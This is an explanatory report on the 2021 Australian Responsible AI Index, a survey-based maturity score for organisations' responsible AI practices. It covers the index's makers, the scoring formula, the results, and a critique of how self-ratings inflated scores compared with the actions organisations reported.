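# The 2021 Australian Responsible AI Index

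## Who produced the 2021 Responsible AI Index, and why?

The Australian Responsible AI Index of 2021 was a survey of 416 people who made decisions about AI strategy in Australian organisations. It scored each organisation out of 100 on its adoption of responsible AI, and its best-known result is that only 8% reached the top group, "Maturing". Ethical AI Advisory, a Sydney consultancy, and Gradient Institute, a non-profit, launched the index. The market research firm Fifth Quadrant was their partner on the survey, and the insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra sponsored it. Most of the detailed 2021 figures used here come from the second edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022*, which is based on fieldwork from October and November 2022 and prints the 2021 results beside its own.

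### Responsible AI and the government's eight principles

Responsible AI means designing and using AI with care for fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and its effects on people. IAG used much the same definition in its launch release, but added the environment. In practice, the term covers fairly ordinary questions, such as whether a bank checks its credit model for bias against women, whether a customer can find out why an AI system rejected a claim and contest the decision, and who in the company is responsible when the system goes wrong.

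The Australian Government had put its own answer on paper two years before the index. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), published on 7 November 2019, has eight parts:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI should do people, society and the environment some good.
- Human-centred values: it should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to decide for themselves.
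- Fairness: it should be open to everyone and should not discriminate unfairly against any person or group.
- Privacy protection and security: it should respect privacy and keep data safe.
- Reliability and safety: it should do what its makers intended it to do.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when they are dealing with an AI system, and when one is significantly affecting them.
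- Contestability: anyone whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its result.
- Accountability: the people responsible for each stage of a system's life should be identifiable and should answer for what it does, and humans should be able to oversee it.

All eight principles are voluntary. Some large firms offered to try them out. Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles* lists National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Microsoft and Telstra among them, along with Flamingo AI, a small company that made virtual assistants for financial firms. But a company could ignore the principles, or endorse them and change nothing, and a survey was one way to find out how many had done each.

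The index's questionnaire drew on the principles in two ways. It asked whether respondents had heard of them, which is how officials could later report that awareness had grown since 2021. And several of the statements on which respondents rated their own organisations track the principles closely. One was about leaders being clearly accountable for the impact of AI systems, another about people being able to understand or challenge a decision made with AI, and a third about checking databases for bias. (The government has since moved on. In October 2025 it folded the eight principles into its Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six recommended practices.)

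### The organisations behind the index

Catriona Wallace, the founder of Flamingo AI, opened Ethical AI Advisory in Sydney in April 2020. In its opening announcement, Ethical AI Advisory (2020) offered boards, chief executives and leadership teams help with designing frameworks and toolkits for ethical AI, as well as education, coaching and mentoring. The firm's rationale was that companies were adopting AI quickly with few laws or regulations to guide them. Wallace's example was the Apple Card, a credit card whose algorithm was heavily criticised for giving men far more credit than women on the same income. By the firm's account, Wallace had also worked with the Human Rights Commissioner, Ed Santow, and the industry minister, Karen Andrews, on the ethics guidelines that the government released in November 2019. Wallace also came up with the idea for the index, which asked about the principles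 in those guidelines.

IAG, the University of Sydney and Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, set up Gradient Institute in December 2018. The founding release, CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes it as an independent not-for-profit that would research the ethics of AI, train people, argue for better policy and release open-source tools. Bill Simpson-Young left Data61 to become the institute's chief executive. Its chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, came from Ambiata, a data company Caetano had co-founded and IAG by then owned.

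iTnews' *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute* describes Julie Batch, then chief customer officer at the insurer IAG, as a "lead partner" of the new institute. Batch hoped IAG would be among the first to use the institute's findings, since the company was using AI to calculate customers' premiums, but stressed that the institute was independent and that other organisations were welcome to contribute. Accounts of who funded the institute differ somewhat. MINT Lab's *Gradient Institute*, a page by a research group that works with the institute, says all three founders funded it jointly, while Fifth Quadrant (2023), in a release for the index's second edition, mentioned only IAG as founder and sponsor. In *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*, Gradient Institute now describes itself as an independent nonprofit that answers to neither commercial nor political interests.

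Ethical AI Advisory, a consultancy, and Gradient Institute signed an alliance in September 2020. Gradient Institute's *Turbocharging ethical AI in Australia* (2020) describes how they would divide the work. The institute would handle the technical side, consulting on how to evaluate, design and measure AI systems and running courses for the professionals who build and manage them. Ethical AI Advisory would handle governance, providing frameworks, toolkits, coaching, keynote speeches, and training for boards and executives. Both had contributed to the government's ethics framework and to a discussion paper on AI that the Human Rights Commission published in December 2019.

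About a year later the two became one organisation. Gradient Institute's *Welcome to the Ethical AI Advisory team* (2021), dated 6 October, announced that Wallace had joined the institute's board and executive team, as chief relationship officer. It mentions the index as one of the projects that had brought them together. The enlarged institute offered research, training, assessment and advice to clients at every level from engineers to the board.

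Two firms have used the name Fifth Quadrant. In 2013 the first was a customer experience consultancy in North Sydney, established in 1998, with Wallace as chief executive (Fifth Quadrant, 2013). It was then running a consulting programme with Ambiata, from which Caetano later joined Gradient Institute. A profile of Wallace by Advance, a network for Australians working abroad, names Wallace as the founder of both Fifth Quadrant and a separate market research firm, ACA Research. Both firms' names appear in the index's second edition. *Australia's ACA Research Becomes Fifth Quadrant* (2023), in Daily Research News Online, reports that ACA Research took over the Fifth Quadrant name in August 2023. So the Fifth Quadrant that published the 2024 and 2025 editions is the former ACA Research, while the partner that Gradient Institute thanked in 2021 was "Fifth Quadrant CX", where CX stands for customer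 experience.

### Who gets the credit, and who owns it

The launch announcements credit the organisations slightly differently. According to IAG's announcement, Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute developed the index in partnership with Fifth Quadrant and then launched it, with IAG and Telstra as sponsors. Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched* lists the other four organisations as its launch partners, without distinguishing developers from sponsors.

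Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) credits Wallace with the concept in its acknowledgements, names Fifth Quadrant as the development partner, and states that the two own the intellectual property. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Full Report* (2024) gives the same account of the index's origin. That account does not mention Gradient Institute, although the press in 2021 credited it with half the work. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because the press was describing who published the index and the later reports describe who conceived it and holds the rights. The merger of October 2021 evidently did not transfer those rights to the institute, and by the second edition the institute's role had shrunk to supporting a project that Wallace led.

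The sponsors included IAG and Telstra. IAG is the parent of NRMA Insurance, CGU and several other brands, and Computer Weekly's *Australian organisations lack maturity in responsible AI* calls it the country's largest general insurer. IAG was also a founder of one of the bodies that launched the index, and a heavy user of AI. Telstra had been among the companies that volunteered to test the government's principles. Neither IAG nor Gradient Institute mentioned a sum when they announced the sponsorship.

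### The launch

The index came out around October 2021. Gradient Institute was already describing it as joint work on 6 October. IAG's release still lists Wallace as chief executive of Ethical AI Advisory, which suggests the index came out close to the merger, perhaps just before it.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a March 2023 briefing to the industry minister, dates the first report to 2022. That must be a mistake, because the same briefing compares the new results with those of 2021. It is an easy mistake to make, since the second edition has 2022 in its title but came out in 2023, and the briefing calls it the 2023 report. The officials also told the minister that they would use the index to judge how well the department's own AI policies were working.

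The public statements at the launch all presented the results as a call to do more. Wallace said that organisations that did not develop AI responsibly were likely to cause unintended harm, "potentially at scale", and that business leaders had a lot of work ahead because only three in ten organisations claimed a high level of capability to deploy it responsibly. (Gradient Institute gave what is presumably the same figure as 32%, but described it more loosely, as the share who believed they were capable of responsible AI at all.) Simpson-Young started from the finding that just over half of the organisations had an AI strategy, and advised organisations to review their algorithms and the underlying databases, monitor what happens to customers, get legal advice on liability, look at best practice abroad, and train boards and executives as well as data scientists and engineers. Batch, by then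 the head of IAG's direct insurance business in Australia, called fair and ethical AI "a societal challenge" and said that the company considered fairness and equality before it used an AI system.

Gradient Institute's notice describes Australian businesses as "Initiating (62%)". The 62 is their average score out of 100, which falls in the "Initiating" band, but it could easily be misread as the share of businesses in that band.

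The makers released a Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool with the report, which Fifth Quadrant hosted on its website. Organisations that had not taken part in the survey could use the tool to measure their own maturity, and Batch presented it as a way to see where an organisation stood on the index and what to do next. In Insurance News' *New Responsible AI Index backed by IAG*, Batch describes the index as a way for organisations to compare themselves with their peers. The makers mainly had in mind companies in the two lower groups, "Planning" and "Initiating", which had yet to build safeguards of their own. Fifth Quadrant later built another tool with the same name for the 2025 edition, and the results from nearly 250 organisations in its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* come from that later tool.

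IAG also described one of its own systems at the launch. After a car accident, the insurer has to decide whether the car is worth repairing or is a total loss, and customers had been waiting more than three weeks for their claims to be processed. IAG's model predicts total losses within days, and sometimes within hours, which cut the wait to a few days.

Before using the model, IAG worked through its own ethics framework and the government's principles, and it gave three examples of this work. Under wellbeing, it checked that the project aimed to benefit customers, with no competing aim, and recorded this so that it could later monitor the system against it. Under reliability and safety, it ran experiments to see whether customers had a good experience, and it set cautious thresholds for the prediction. A model of this kind typically estimates the probability that a car is beyond repair,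 and the insurer chooses how high that probability must be before anyone acts on it. With a high threshold, fewer customers are wrongly told that a repairable car is a write-off, but more of the real write-offs have to wait for an ordinary assessment. Under fairness, IAG considered who might benefit from the system and who might be harmed.

The example is useful mainly because it turns three rather abstract principles into things a project team can do. It is weak evidence that the system worked well. By May 2023, the system had supported automatic messages to around 20,000 customers, according to Chris Dolman, an IAG manager quoted by Fifth Quadrant. But IAG gave no figure, then or at the launch, for how often the model had been wrong about a car.

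## How did the survey turn answers into a maturity score?

The maturity score gave up to 75 points for respondents' ratings of how well their organisation handled AI, and up to 25 for which of 13 concrete actions they said it had taken. Fifth Quadrant described this method in the second edition. The 2021 survey very probably used it too, because the second edition compares the two years directly, down to each statement and action in the model. IAG also used the same four group names at the 2021 launch.

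### Who could answer

Fifth Quadrant sought people with influence over their organisation's AI strategy, such as chief information officers, chief technology officers and heads of data. The organisation had to be based in Australia, have at least 20 employees, and either use AI already or plan to within 12 months. The index therefore leaves out small businesses, as well as larger ones that weren't using AI or planning to soon. It relies on respondents' accounts of their own organisations.

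These details come only from the 2022 edition and may not hold for 2021. In 2022, Fifth Quadrant gave a ten-minute online questionnaire to an online business panel (a pool of business people recruited by a survey supplier). A third of the respondents were chief information or technology officers, 15% were heads of analytics and 9% were chief executives. About half of the organisations had fewer than 250 employees.

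The 2022 sample had too many technology and telecommunications companies, so Fifth Quadrant weighted it back to the industry mix of 2021. That makes the two years easier to compare, but it doesn't bring either sample closer to the actual mix of Australian businesses. Fifth Quadrant says in *Designing Responsible AI Systems*, its short case study of the project, that the range of sizes, industries and locations ensures "an accurate representation of the Australian business landscape". But a sample can include every kind of business without including them in the right proportions.

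Ten minutes was also rather short for a questionnaire this long. Going by the published charts, a respondent whose organisation already used AI had 93 items to rate in 2022, plus several lists to tick. Even a respondent who spent no time on the lists had only about six seconds per rating. The ratings that make up three quarters of the score are therefore probably quick impressions.

### The 16 statements

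Respondents marked their organisation's performance on 16 statements, from 0 ("extremely poor") to 10 ("excellent"). The statements fall into five categories:

| Category | Statements | An example, in brief | Most points one statement can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and leadership | 4 | Formal routines, such as rewards, encourage responsible use of AI | 3.75 |
| Governance | 4 | The organisation scrutinises AI suppliers' systems for harm, deception and unfair treatment | 3.75 |
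| People and skills | 3 | Designers and developers know the ethical risks of their work and how to address them | 5 |
| Data and security | 3 | The organisation reviews its databases for bias | 5 |
| Monitoring and review | 2 | Clear metrics trigger a correction when an AI system goes wrong | 7.5 |

The last column follows from the weighting. Each category is worth 15 points however many statements it has, so a monitoring statement counts twice as much as a strategy statement. This assumes a simple average within each category, which is the natural reading of Fifth Quadrant's description. If an organisation that gives itself 7 on everything raises one strategy statement to 10, its score goes up by about 1.1 points. Raising one monitoring statement to 10 instead adds about 2.3 points.

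Fifth Quadrant doesn't argue for giving monitoring extra weight, though a case could be made. The difference in weight looks like a side effect of having only two statements in that category. It can't have mattered much to the national average, because the 2021 ratings were similar in all five categories, but it could affect the score of an organisation that is strong in one area and weak in another.

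A bigger difficulty is that many of the statements combine several claims. One strategy statement covers having a strategy for responsible AI, keeping it up to date with best practice and international frameworks, and continually reviewing it. A company that wrote a good strategy in 2019 but never reviewed or updated it could reasonably answer 3 or 7. The scale is also labelled only at its two ends, so a strict respondent and a generous one could give the same practice very different marks.

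### The 13 actions

For the other part of the score, respondents said which of these steps their organisation had taken as part of its approach to deploying AI:

- looked at best practice and frameworks from around the world
- talked to its leadership teams about responsible AI
- checked the systems and processes that its AI vendors use
- assessed what its AI could mean for human rights, for better or worse
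- produced materials to help people make decisions
- checked its databases for bias
- taken on technical consultants or staff
- taken on non-technical consultants or staff
- sought advice from experts in ethical AI
- recruited a more diverse workforce
- checked its AI algorithms for bias
- tracked how customers or employees fared
- obtained legal advice on where it might be liable

Each action is worth 25/13 points, or about 1.9. Companies answer yes or no for each action, so spending an afternoon checking one database scores the same as running a permanent programme of checks. Hiring a technical consultant, which a company might do simply to get its AI working, scores the same as evaluating the risks to human rights.

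Some of the actions are hard to take before an organisation has any AI. In 2022, about a third of the sample was still implementing AI or only planning to, and these organisations had few outcomes to monitor. They could still rate how routinely they monitored their systems, but it is unclear what that rating would mean.

Several actions also have a matching statement on which organisations rate themselves. For example, an organisation earns 1.9 points if it has reviewed its databases for bias. It earns 5 points if it rates its reviewing of databases as excellent, even if it doesn't report having done a review.

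The score doesn't count answers about which actions organisations planned for the next 12 months. It also excludes answers about a further list of practices that the 2022 questionnaire gave AI users, including impact assessments and ethics training for employees.

### The formula

Put together, the two parts give:

**Score = 7.5 × (average of the five category means) + 25 × (actions taken ÷ 13)**

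The category means run from 0 to 10, so multiplying their average by 7.5 gives at most 75 points. If an organisation has category means of 8, 7, 6, 7 and 7, their average is 7, which gives 52.5 points. Having taken four of the actions would add 7.7 points, for a total of 60.2.

Fifth Quadrant says it "rebased" the total to 100 after the calculation but doesn't explain how. This may only mean that it converted the raw answers to a scale that stops at 100, which the formula already does. But it could also mean that it stretched the scores further, so worked examples can only be illustrative.

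The published 2021 averages allow a rough check. The shares of organisations that had taken each action add up to an average of 3.75 actions per organisation, worth 7.2 points. The mean score was 61.6, so the other 54.4 points must have come from the ratings, which requires an average rating of about 7.25. This fits the published ratings well, since roughly 27% were between 0 and 6, 43% were 7 or 8, and 29% were 9 or 10, which gives an average of 7.25 if the low ratings had a mean of about 4.5. Any further rebasing therefore probably changed the average very little, although it could have spread individual scores out or moved them closer together.

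### The four segments

Fifth Quadrant then sorted the scores into four maturity segments. The copy of the second edition that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law includes a description of each:

| Segment | Score | Published description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0–49 | At an early stage of deploying AI; after quick commercial benefits, without pausing over the ethics |
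| Initiating | 50–64 | Lacks confidence to deploy AI, knowledge of responsible AI, and support from leaders |
| Developing | 65–79 | Has guidelines for responsible use of AI and a strong culture of data protection and security |
| Maturing | 80 and over | Has auditing processes for AI, a strong focus on its moral implications, and outside specialists and advisers |

The segment descriptions are best read as sketches of a typical member, because nothing in the formula ties them to the scores. An organisation can score 60 with committed leaders and poor monitoring, or with uncommitted leaders and good monitoring, and it will be "Initiating" either way. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022 Executive Summary* groups the segments into a less mature pair and a more mature pair, and words its descriptions more carefully. It says that the less mature organisations "may"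 lack confidence, knowledge or leadership support, and that the more mature ones have auditing processes "and/or" guidelines.

The segment names can also mislead, because they sound like stages of AI adoption. In 2022, 23 of the 51 organisations in the Planning segment were already using AI, while 5 of the 15 in the Maturing segment were not. Those five scored 80 or more based largely on their own opinion of how they handled a technology they were still introducing or had yet to introduce.

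Fifth Quadrant doesn't explain why it chose these cut-offs, and one of them is close to the 2021 median score of 63.2. Under the formula, one more action would have raised an organisation with that score to 65.1, moving it from Initiating to Developing.

### Do the actions correct for over-rating?

People responsible for AI strategy have an obvious reason to think well of it. Fifth Quadrant says that the count of actions "corrects any over-rating by respondents of their self-assessed performance". This claim can be tested with three invented organisations. The last column shows the result if ratings and actions each made up half of the score, with the same cut-offs.

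| Organisation | Self-rating on every statement | Actions taken | Score | Score if actions counted for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 67.5 (Developing) | 45.0 (Planning) |
| B | 10 | 3 | 80.8 (Maturing) | 61.5 (Initiating) |
| C | 7 | 13 | 77.5 (Developing) | 85.0 (Maturing) |

Organisation A has taken none of the actions but is still classed as Developing, a segment the Index describes as having guidelines and a strong culture of data protection. Organisation B reaches the top segment with three actions, fewer than the 2021 average. Those three could be hiring a technical consultant, getting legal advice and talking to its leadership, so it may not have reviewed any algorithm, database or vendor. Organisation C has taken every action on the list but scores lower than B because it rates itself less highly.

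The number of actions has some effect on the score. An organisation that has taken no actions can't score more than 75, and even one with perfect ratings needs three actions to reach 80, so a respondent's ratings alone can't place an organisation in the Maturing segment.

This limits the score of an organisation that has taken no actions, but the limit is fairly high. The formula simply adds the two parts together, so it doesn't correct for over-rating by deducting more from organisations whose high ratings have little to support them. Suppose two organisations have taken no actions and are equally poor at managing AI, but one honestly rates itself 5 throughout while the other claims 9. Both miss out on the same 25 points, and they score 37.5 and 67.5. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the second organisation's exaggeration.

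One extra point on every rating raises the score by 7.5 points, as much as about four actions do. If every respondent in 2021 had set each rating one point too high, the true mean score would have been about 54 instead of 61.6.

The scores depend heavily on the weights. If actions made up half of the score, C would come out well ahead of B, and A would drop to the bottom segment. Fifth Quadrant says it gave actions a quarter of the weight to reflect how important it is that they match what people report about themselves, but that reason could equally support giving them half.

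There are still decent reasons to keep self-ratings in some form. A list of 13 actions will miss some useful work, and a tick can't show whether a review was thorough, whereas a candid rating might. But the formula can't distinguish candid ratings from flattering ones. Fifth Quadrant later moved towards counting practices, and its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* groups organisations by their adoption of 38 of them.

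## What did the index find, and did practice match what organisations said?

The 2021 index put only 33 of its 416 organisations, or 8%, in the Maturing segment. Yet on each of the 16 statements about responsible AI, at least 69% of respondents rated their own organisation 7 out of 10 or higher. Far fewer reported acting on it, with each of the 13 actions reported by no more than 34%.

### How the organisations scored

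These are the 2021 results by segment, from the charts in Fifth Quadrant's second edition:

| Segment | Organisations | Share of sample | Already used AI | Had an AI strategy for all divisions | Knew of the AI Ethics Principles | Thought benefits of responsible AI outweighed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 83 | 20% | 55% | 34% | 45% | 31% |
| Initiating | 140 | 34% | 56% | 36% | 54% | 37% |
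| Developing | 160 | 38% | 72% | 68% | 58% | 57% |
| Maturing | 33 | 8% | 94% | 73% | 94% | 79% |
| All | 416 | 100% | 65% | 51% | 57% | 47% |

The mean score was 61.6 and the median 63.2, both in the Initiating band. Developing was the largest group, but Planning and Initiating together held 223 organisations, just over half of the sample. If 16 of those 223 had scored at least 65, the median would have been in the Developing band.

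More than half of the organisations in the Planning segment already used AI, about the same share as in the Initiating segment. Planning organisations were slightly more likely to use it broadly across the business (28% against 23%). The two groups were about equally likely to have an AI strategy for the whole organisation, while the share with such a strategy was almost twice as high in the Developing segment.

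Nearly all the Maturing organisations used AI, but most (55%) used it only in a limited part of the business. It may be easier to look after a few systems well than many. The group had only 33 organisations, so each one accounts for three percentage points, and small differences from the other groups mean little.

Organisations with 250 to 999 employees had the highest average score, 64.7. Those with 1,000 or more averaged 62.7, those with 100 to 249 averaged 62.5, and those with 20 to 99 averaged 58.0. The smallest organisations scored somewhat lower, but size made little difference above 100 employees, and Fifth Quadrant didn't consider it a strong indicator of maturity. The widest gap, 6.7 points, is less than an organisation would gain by rating itself one point higher on everything.

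Gradient Institute reported that manufacturing, financial services and telecommunications scored highest, but didn't give their scores. Fifth Quadrant left the 2021 industry scores out of the second edition because it had since grouped the industries differently. The sponsors come from two of the top-scoring industries, telecommunications and financial services, which includes insurance. This isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since companies in industries that use a lot of AI have more reason to sponsor an index like this one.

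### Strategy, awareness and confidence

The index found that 86% of organisations had an AI strategy of some kind, and nearly all of the rest were planning one. The strategy covered all divisions and was tied to the wider business strategy at 51% of organisations, and covered some divisions at another 35%. At the launch, Simpson-Young understated the total by saying that "just over half" had an AI strategy, and Computer Weekly and Insurance News repeated the figure. Fifth Quadrant's 2023 release correctly described it as the share with an "enterprise-wide" strategy.

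Having an AI strategy is weak evidence that an organisation uses AI responsibly. A plan to automate a call centre would count as a strategy even if it didn't cover what happens to callers the system misunderstands. A third of the Planning organisations, which scored lowest for responsible AI, had an AI strategy for the whole business.

Two years after the government published its AI Ethics Principles, 57% of respondents said they had heard of them before taking the survey. Awareness was 94% in the Maturing segment (31 of 33 organisations), but only 58% in Developing and 54% in Initiating. The index describes Developing organisations as having guidelines for responsible AI, yet at about 67 of the 160, the respondent in charge of AI strategy hadn't heard of the government's principles. Those organisations could have been using other guidelines, from a parent company or an international body,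 which the question wouldn't have picked up.

The 32% capability figure reported at the launch probably also makes respondents sound much more modest than they were, because Gradient Institute worded it more loosely than the second edition did. The second edition asked respondents to rate their capability from 0 to 10 and counted only a 9 or 10 as "highly capable". In 2022 that was also 32%, and another 51% gave themselves a 7 or 8. It seems likely that the 2021 answers followed the same pattern, since the other ratings were so similar. If they did, most respondents thought their organisation was at least fairly capable.

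Among respondents, 47% thought the benefits of designing and building a responsible AI system outweighed the costs, and 43% thought the two were roughly equal. The rest were split about evenly between those who thought the costs were greater and those who weren't sure. Fifth Quadrant's executive summary gives 49% instead of 47%, which is about what one would expect from leaving out the people who weren't sure. The 2023 release used the higher figure when it reported a rise of 12 points, while the full charts show a rise of 14.

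Belief in the benefits rose steadily with maturity, from 31% of Planning organisations to 79% of Maturing ones. Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, later drew on this pattern in Digital Nation's *CEOs play a pivotal role in an effective responsible AI strategy*. He argued that companies in an AI arms race hold back on responsible AI because they fear it will slow innovation, and that this fear is unfounded because more mature organisations believe the benefits outweigh the costs.

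The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. Organisations that expected responsible AI to benefit them would have been more willing to invest in it, and so more likely to score highly. People who have spent money on something also have a motive to think it was worth it. The survey collected only opinions, and testing the claim would have required measuring what happened to these companies, such as how long their projects took or how many customers they lost.

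### What organisations said and what they had done

The table below pairs six of the self-rated statements with the nearest action, using the 2021 figures. Fifth Quadrant charted the ratings and actions separately and did not pair them. The statement and action in each pair don't always describe exactly the same thing.

| Statement | Rated 7 or more | Rated 9 or 10 | Nearest action | Reported the action |
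|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing databases for bias | 74% | 30% | Reviewed databases for bias | 30% |
| Scrutinising AI suppliers' systems and processes | 75% | 28% | Reviewed AI vendors' systems and processes | 31% |
| Routinely monitoring AI systems with clear metrics | 69% | 27% | Monitored outcomes for customers or employees | 30% |
| Hiring or engaging a diverse workforce | 73% | 29% | Hired a more diverse workforce | 24% |
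| Keeping a responsible AI strategy up to date with best practice and international frameworks | 75% | 28% | Reviewed global best practice and frameworks | 30% |
| Having leaders who are demonstrably committed to responsible AI | 76% | 33% | Engaged leadership teams on responsible AI | 28% |

The action chart in the second edition has two figures for each action, and the higher one is always from 2021.

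The first row is the most informative because the statement and the action are almost the same. About 74% of respondents rated their organisation 7 or more at reviewing its databases for bias, and 30% said it had reviewed them. Even if all of that 30% also gave a rating of 7 or more, at least 44% of the sample gave a rating that high without reporting a review. The same subtraction gives at least 44% for suppliers, 39% for monitoring and 49% for diversity.

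The fifth row is nearly as awkward, because it is hard to see how an organisation could keep its strategy up to date with international frameworks without looking at any. Only 57% of respondents had heard of the Australian Government's principles, so at least 18% must have rated their organisation 7 or more at keeping up with best practice without knowing about those principles.

The other pairs compare things that are less closely related. A company could check its fraud model's accuracy every week, and deserve a good mark for monitoring, without tracking what happens to the customers the model flags. A company with an already diverse workforce might not have hired to make it more diverse, and its leaders might have been committed to responsible AI without anyone needing to engage them. These two rows probably overstate the gap between what organisations said and what they did.

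Many organisations had little AI to act on, which may also explain some of the difference, but not most of it. In 2021, 18% were still implementing their first systems and another 18% only intended to within a year. Even if the 30% of organisations that had reviewed a database all came from the 65% that already used AI, fewer than half of the AI users had done a review. The same is true of every action in the table.

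The organisations not yet using AI also make the ratings harder to believe. One of the 16 statements sets a demanding standard of regular, independent peer review for all aspects of any AI system whose decisions have a material impact on people. On this statement, 72% of respondents gave their organisation 7 or more. Only 65% of organisations were using AI, so at least 7% of respondents must have given a good mark for reviewing systems that weren't yet in use.

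The ratings are also suspiciously even. The share of respondents giving 7 or more ranged only from 69% to 76% across the 16 statements. Yet the statements cover things as different as protecting personal information, which Australian businesses had been dealing with for years, and rewarding staff for using AI responsibly, which was probably new to most of them. Respondents seem to have relied on a general good impression of their organisation rather than judging each statement separately.

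The survey probably also missed some actions that organisations had taken. Respondents have to give some answer to a rating question, but when hurrying down a list of actions they can easily skip one that applies. A chief information officer may also not know whether the legal team has taken advice on liability, or what a supplier's contract manager has checked.

The size of the difference also depends on which ratings count as high. In every row of the table, the share of respondents giving a 9 or 10 is within five percentage points of the share reporting the action. A 7 or 8 may have meant only "we're doing all right", and the respondents who gave a 9 or 10 may mostly have been those whose organisations had taken the action. If so, the ratings are less inflated than they look.

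The published charts give only totals, so they don't show whether the organisations with top marks were also the ones that had taken the actions. The scores do rule out the most favourable possibility, that one group of about 30% was excellent at everything and had taken the actions to match. Under the formula, an organisation that averaged 9 on its ratings and had taken seven of the 13 actions would score about 81, which is Maturing. Only 33 organisations reached that level. So unless Fifth Quadrant's final rescaling changed the scores substantially, no more than 8% of the sample can have combined top marks with even half of the actions.

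### Which actions were most common?

The most common actions were hiring technical consultants or staff (34%) and consulting specialists in ethical AI (33%). Reviewing algorithms for bias (31%) came next, along with most of the actions in the table above. Fewer organisations had evaluated the risks and opportunities for human rights (29%), developed materials to aid decision-making (27%), taken legal advice on liability (25%) or hired non-technical consultants or staff (23%). Another Fifth Quadrant chart describes the materials as explaining "the AI inputs and decision-making processes", which makes them more relevant to transparency than the shorter wording suggests.

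Cost doesn't seem to have determined which actions organisations took. Fewer had talked to their leadership team about responsible AI (28%) than had hired technical people, although talking to leadership is about the cheapest action on the list.

### How much of the score came from self-ratings?

About 54 of the 61.6 points in the mean score came from self-ratings. Organisations received about 73% of the points available for self-ratings, but only 29% of the points available for what they had done.

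If ratings and actions had each made up half of the score, the 2021 mean would have been about 51, barely inside the Initiating band. Based on actions alone, it would have been 29, well down in the Planning band. This score is too harsh, since not every organisation needs to take all 13 actions. A wholesaler that uses one bought-in system to forecast stock levels has little reason to assess human rights or hire an ethicist.

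### What the makers recommended

Five of the steps Simpson-Young urged at the launch, such as reviewing algorithms and getting legal advice, are among the 13 actions. In 2021, between 25% and 31% of organisations had done each of the five. An organisation with the mean score that had done none of them would gain almost 10 points by doing them all, and would move up to Developing. Simpson-Young also recommended training, which isn't one of the 13 actions. However, one of the statements covers the ethical knowledge of designers and developers, and 71% of respondents gave their organisation 7 or more for that.

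In its notice, Gradient Institute called the "Responsible AI gap" an opportunity for businesses to build a trusted brand. In its release, IAG called for more investment in responsible AI strategies, but 75% of respondents already gave their organisation's strategy a good rating, so a lack of strategies was probably not the main problem.

By the second edition the makers were concentrating on practice, and Fifth Quadrant's executive summary set out seven steps:

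- Work out how a system will affect people, for good and ill, so that the organisation can decide which effects to deal with first.
- Reduce the risk that it creates inequalities or makes existing ones worse.
- Try it out on a small scale, where unforeseen effects will do less damage.
- Keep checking it against ethical objectives as well as business ones.
- Tell users that an AI system is operating.
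- Make sure that the people who design and deploy AI know enough to make ethical decisions.
- Be clear about who is accountable for each aspect of the system.

These are more useful to a project team than a general call for investment, and several resemble what IAG said it had done with its model for written-off cars. But they don't match the index very well. Small-scale trials, for instance, are not among the 13 actions, so an organisation that tested every system on a few hundred customers before release would earn no action points for it.

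## How far can the 2021 figures be trusted, and what did later editions show?

The 2021 index is fairly good evidence that few of the organisations it surveyed had gone far with responsible AI, but much weaker evidence about Australian organisations in general. Later editions support the first conclusion, though they also show how easily the figures change. The average score held steady in 2022 even though all 13 actions became less common, and it fell by 18 points in 2024, after Fifth Quadrant changed the scoring.

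### Who answered

One person answered for each organisation, and nobody checked the answers, which is normal for a business survey. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 large companies for Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, they acknowledge that people tend to give answers that make them look good, that surveys attract positive answers in general, and that those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. They don't discuss the Australian index, but the same weaknesses apply to it. They also screened out people who finished unusually fast or gave the same answer throughout. Fifth Quadrant doesn't describe any such screening, so answers of this kind may partly explain why the 2021 ratings were so even.

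If respondents overstated what their organisations did, fewer than 8% belonged in the top segment. Overstatement would therefore strengthen the headline finding that few organisations had reached that level.

The choice of respondents is a harder problem, because if they came from an online business panel, as the 2022 respondents did, nobody knows how their employers differ from other firms. Leaving out firms with no plans for AI is reasonable, since they have no AI to manage responsibly, but it means the 8% is a share only of organisations that use AI or plan to.

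Weighting can correct some of this. Fifth Quadrant also runs the SME AI Pulse, a monthly survey of small and medium businesses, for the National AI Centre, the government body that supports AI adoption. According to the Centre's *AI adoption insights*, Fifth Quadrant weights that survey by industry, state and number of employees, but it weighted the 2022 index only by industry, and only to match the 2021 sample. In 2022, 180 of the 439 respondents (41%) scored in the Developing band, but the published share is 37%, presumably because of the weighting.

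### How precise is the 8%?

If the 416 organisations had been a random sample, the 33 in the Maturing segment would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 11% for the true share. That range accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and the effect of using a panel could be larger.

In 2021, organisations with 20 to 99 employees had the lowest average score, 58.0. A year later they had the highest, 64.0, while the average fell in every larger group. Fifth Quadrant interpreted this as a sign that smaller companies were taking a more mature approach. It seems more likely that the panel had supplied a different set of small companies, since a six-point rise in one year would be remarkable when organisations overall were reporting fewer actions.

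The "only 8%" figure also partly reflects Fifth Quadrant's choice of 80 as the cut-off for the top segment. If the scores followed a bell curve that fits the published segments, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, a cut-off of 75 would have put about 15% of organisations in the top segment, and a cut-off of 70 about a quarter. Fifth Quadrant did keep the cut-off at 80 for 2022.

### Did the makers have a reason to find a problem?

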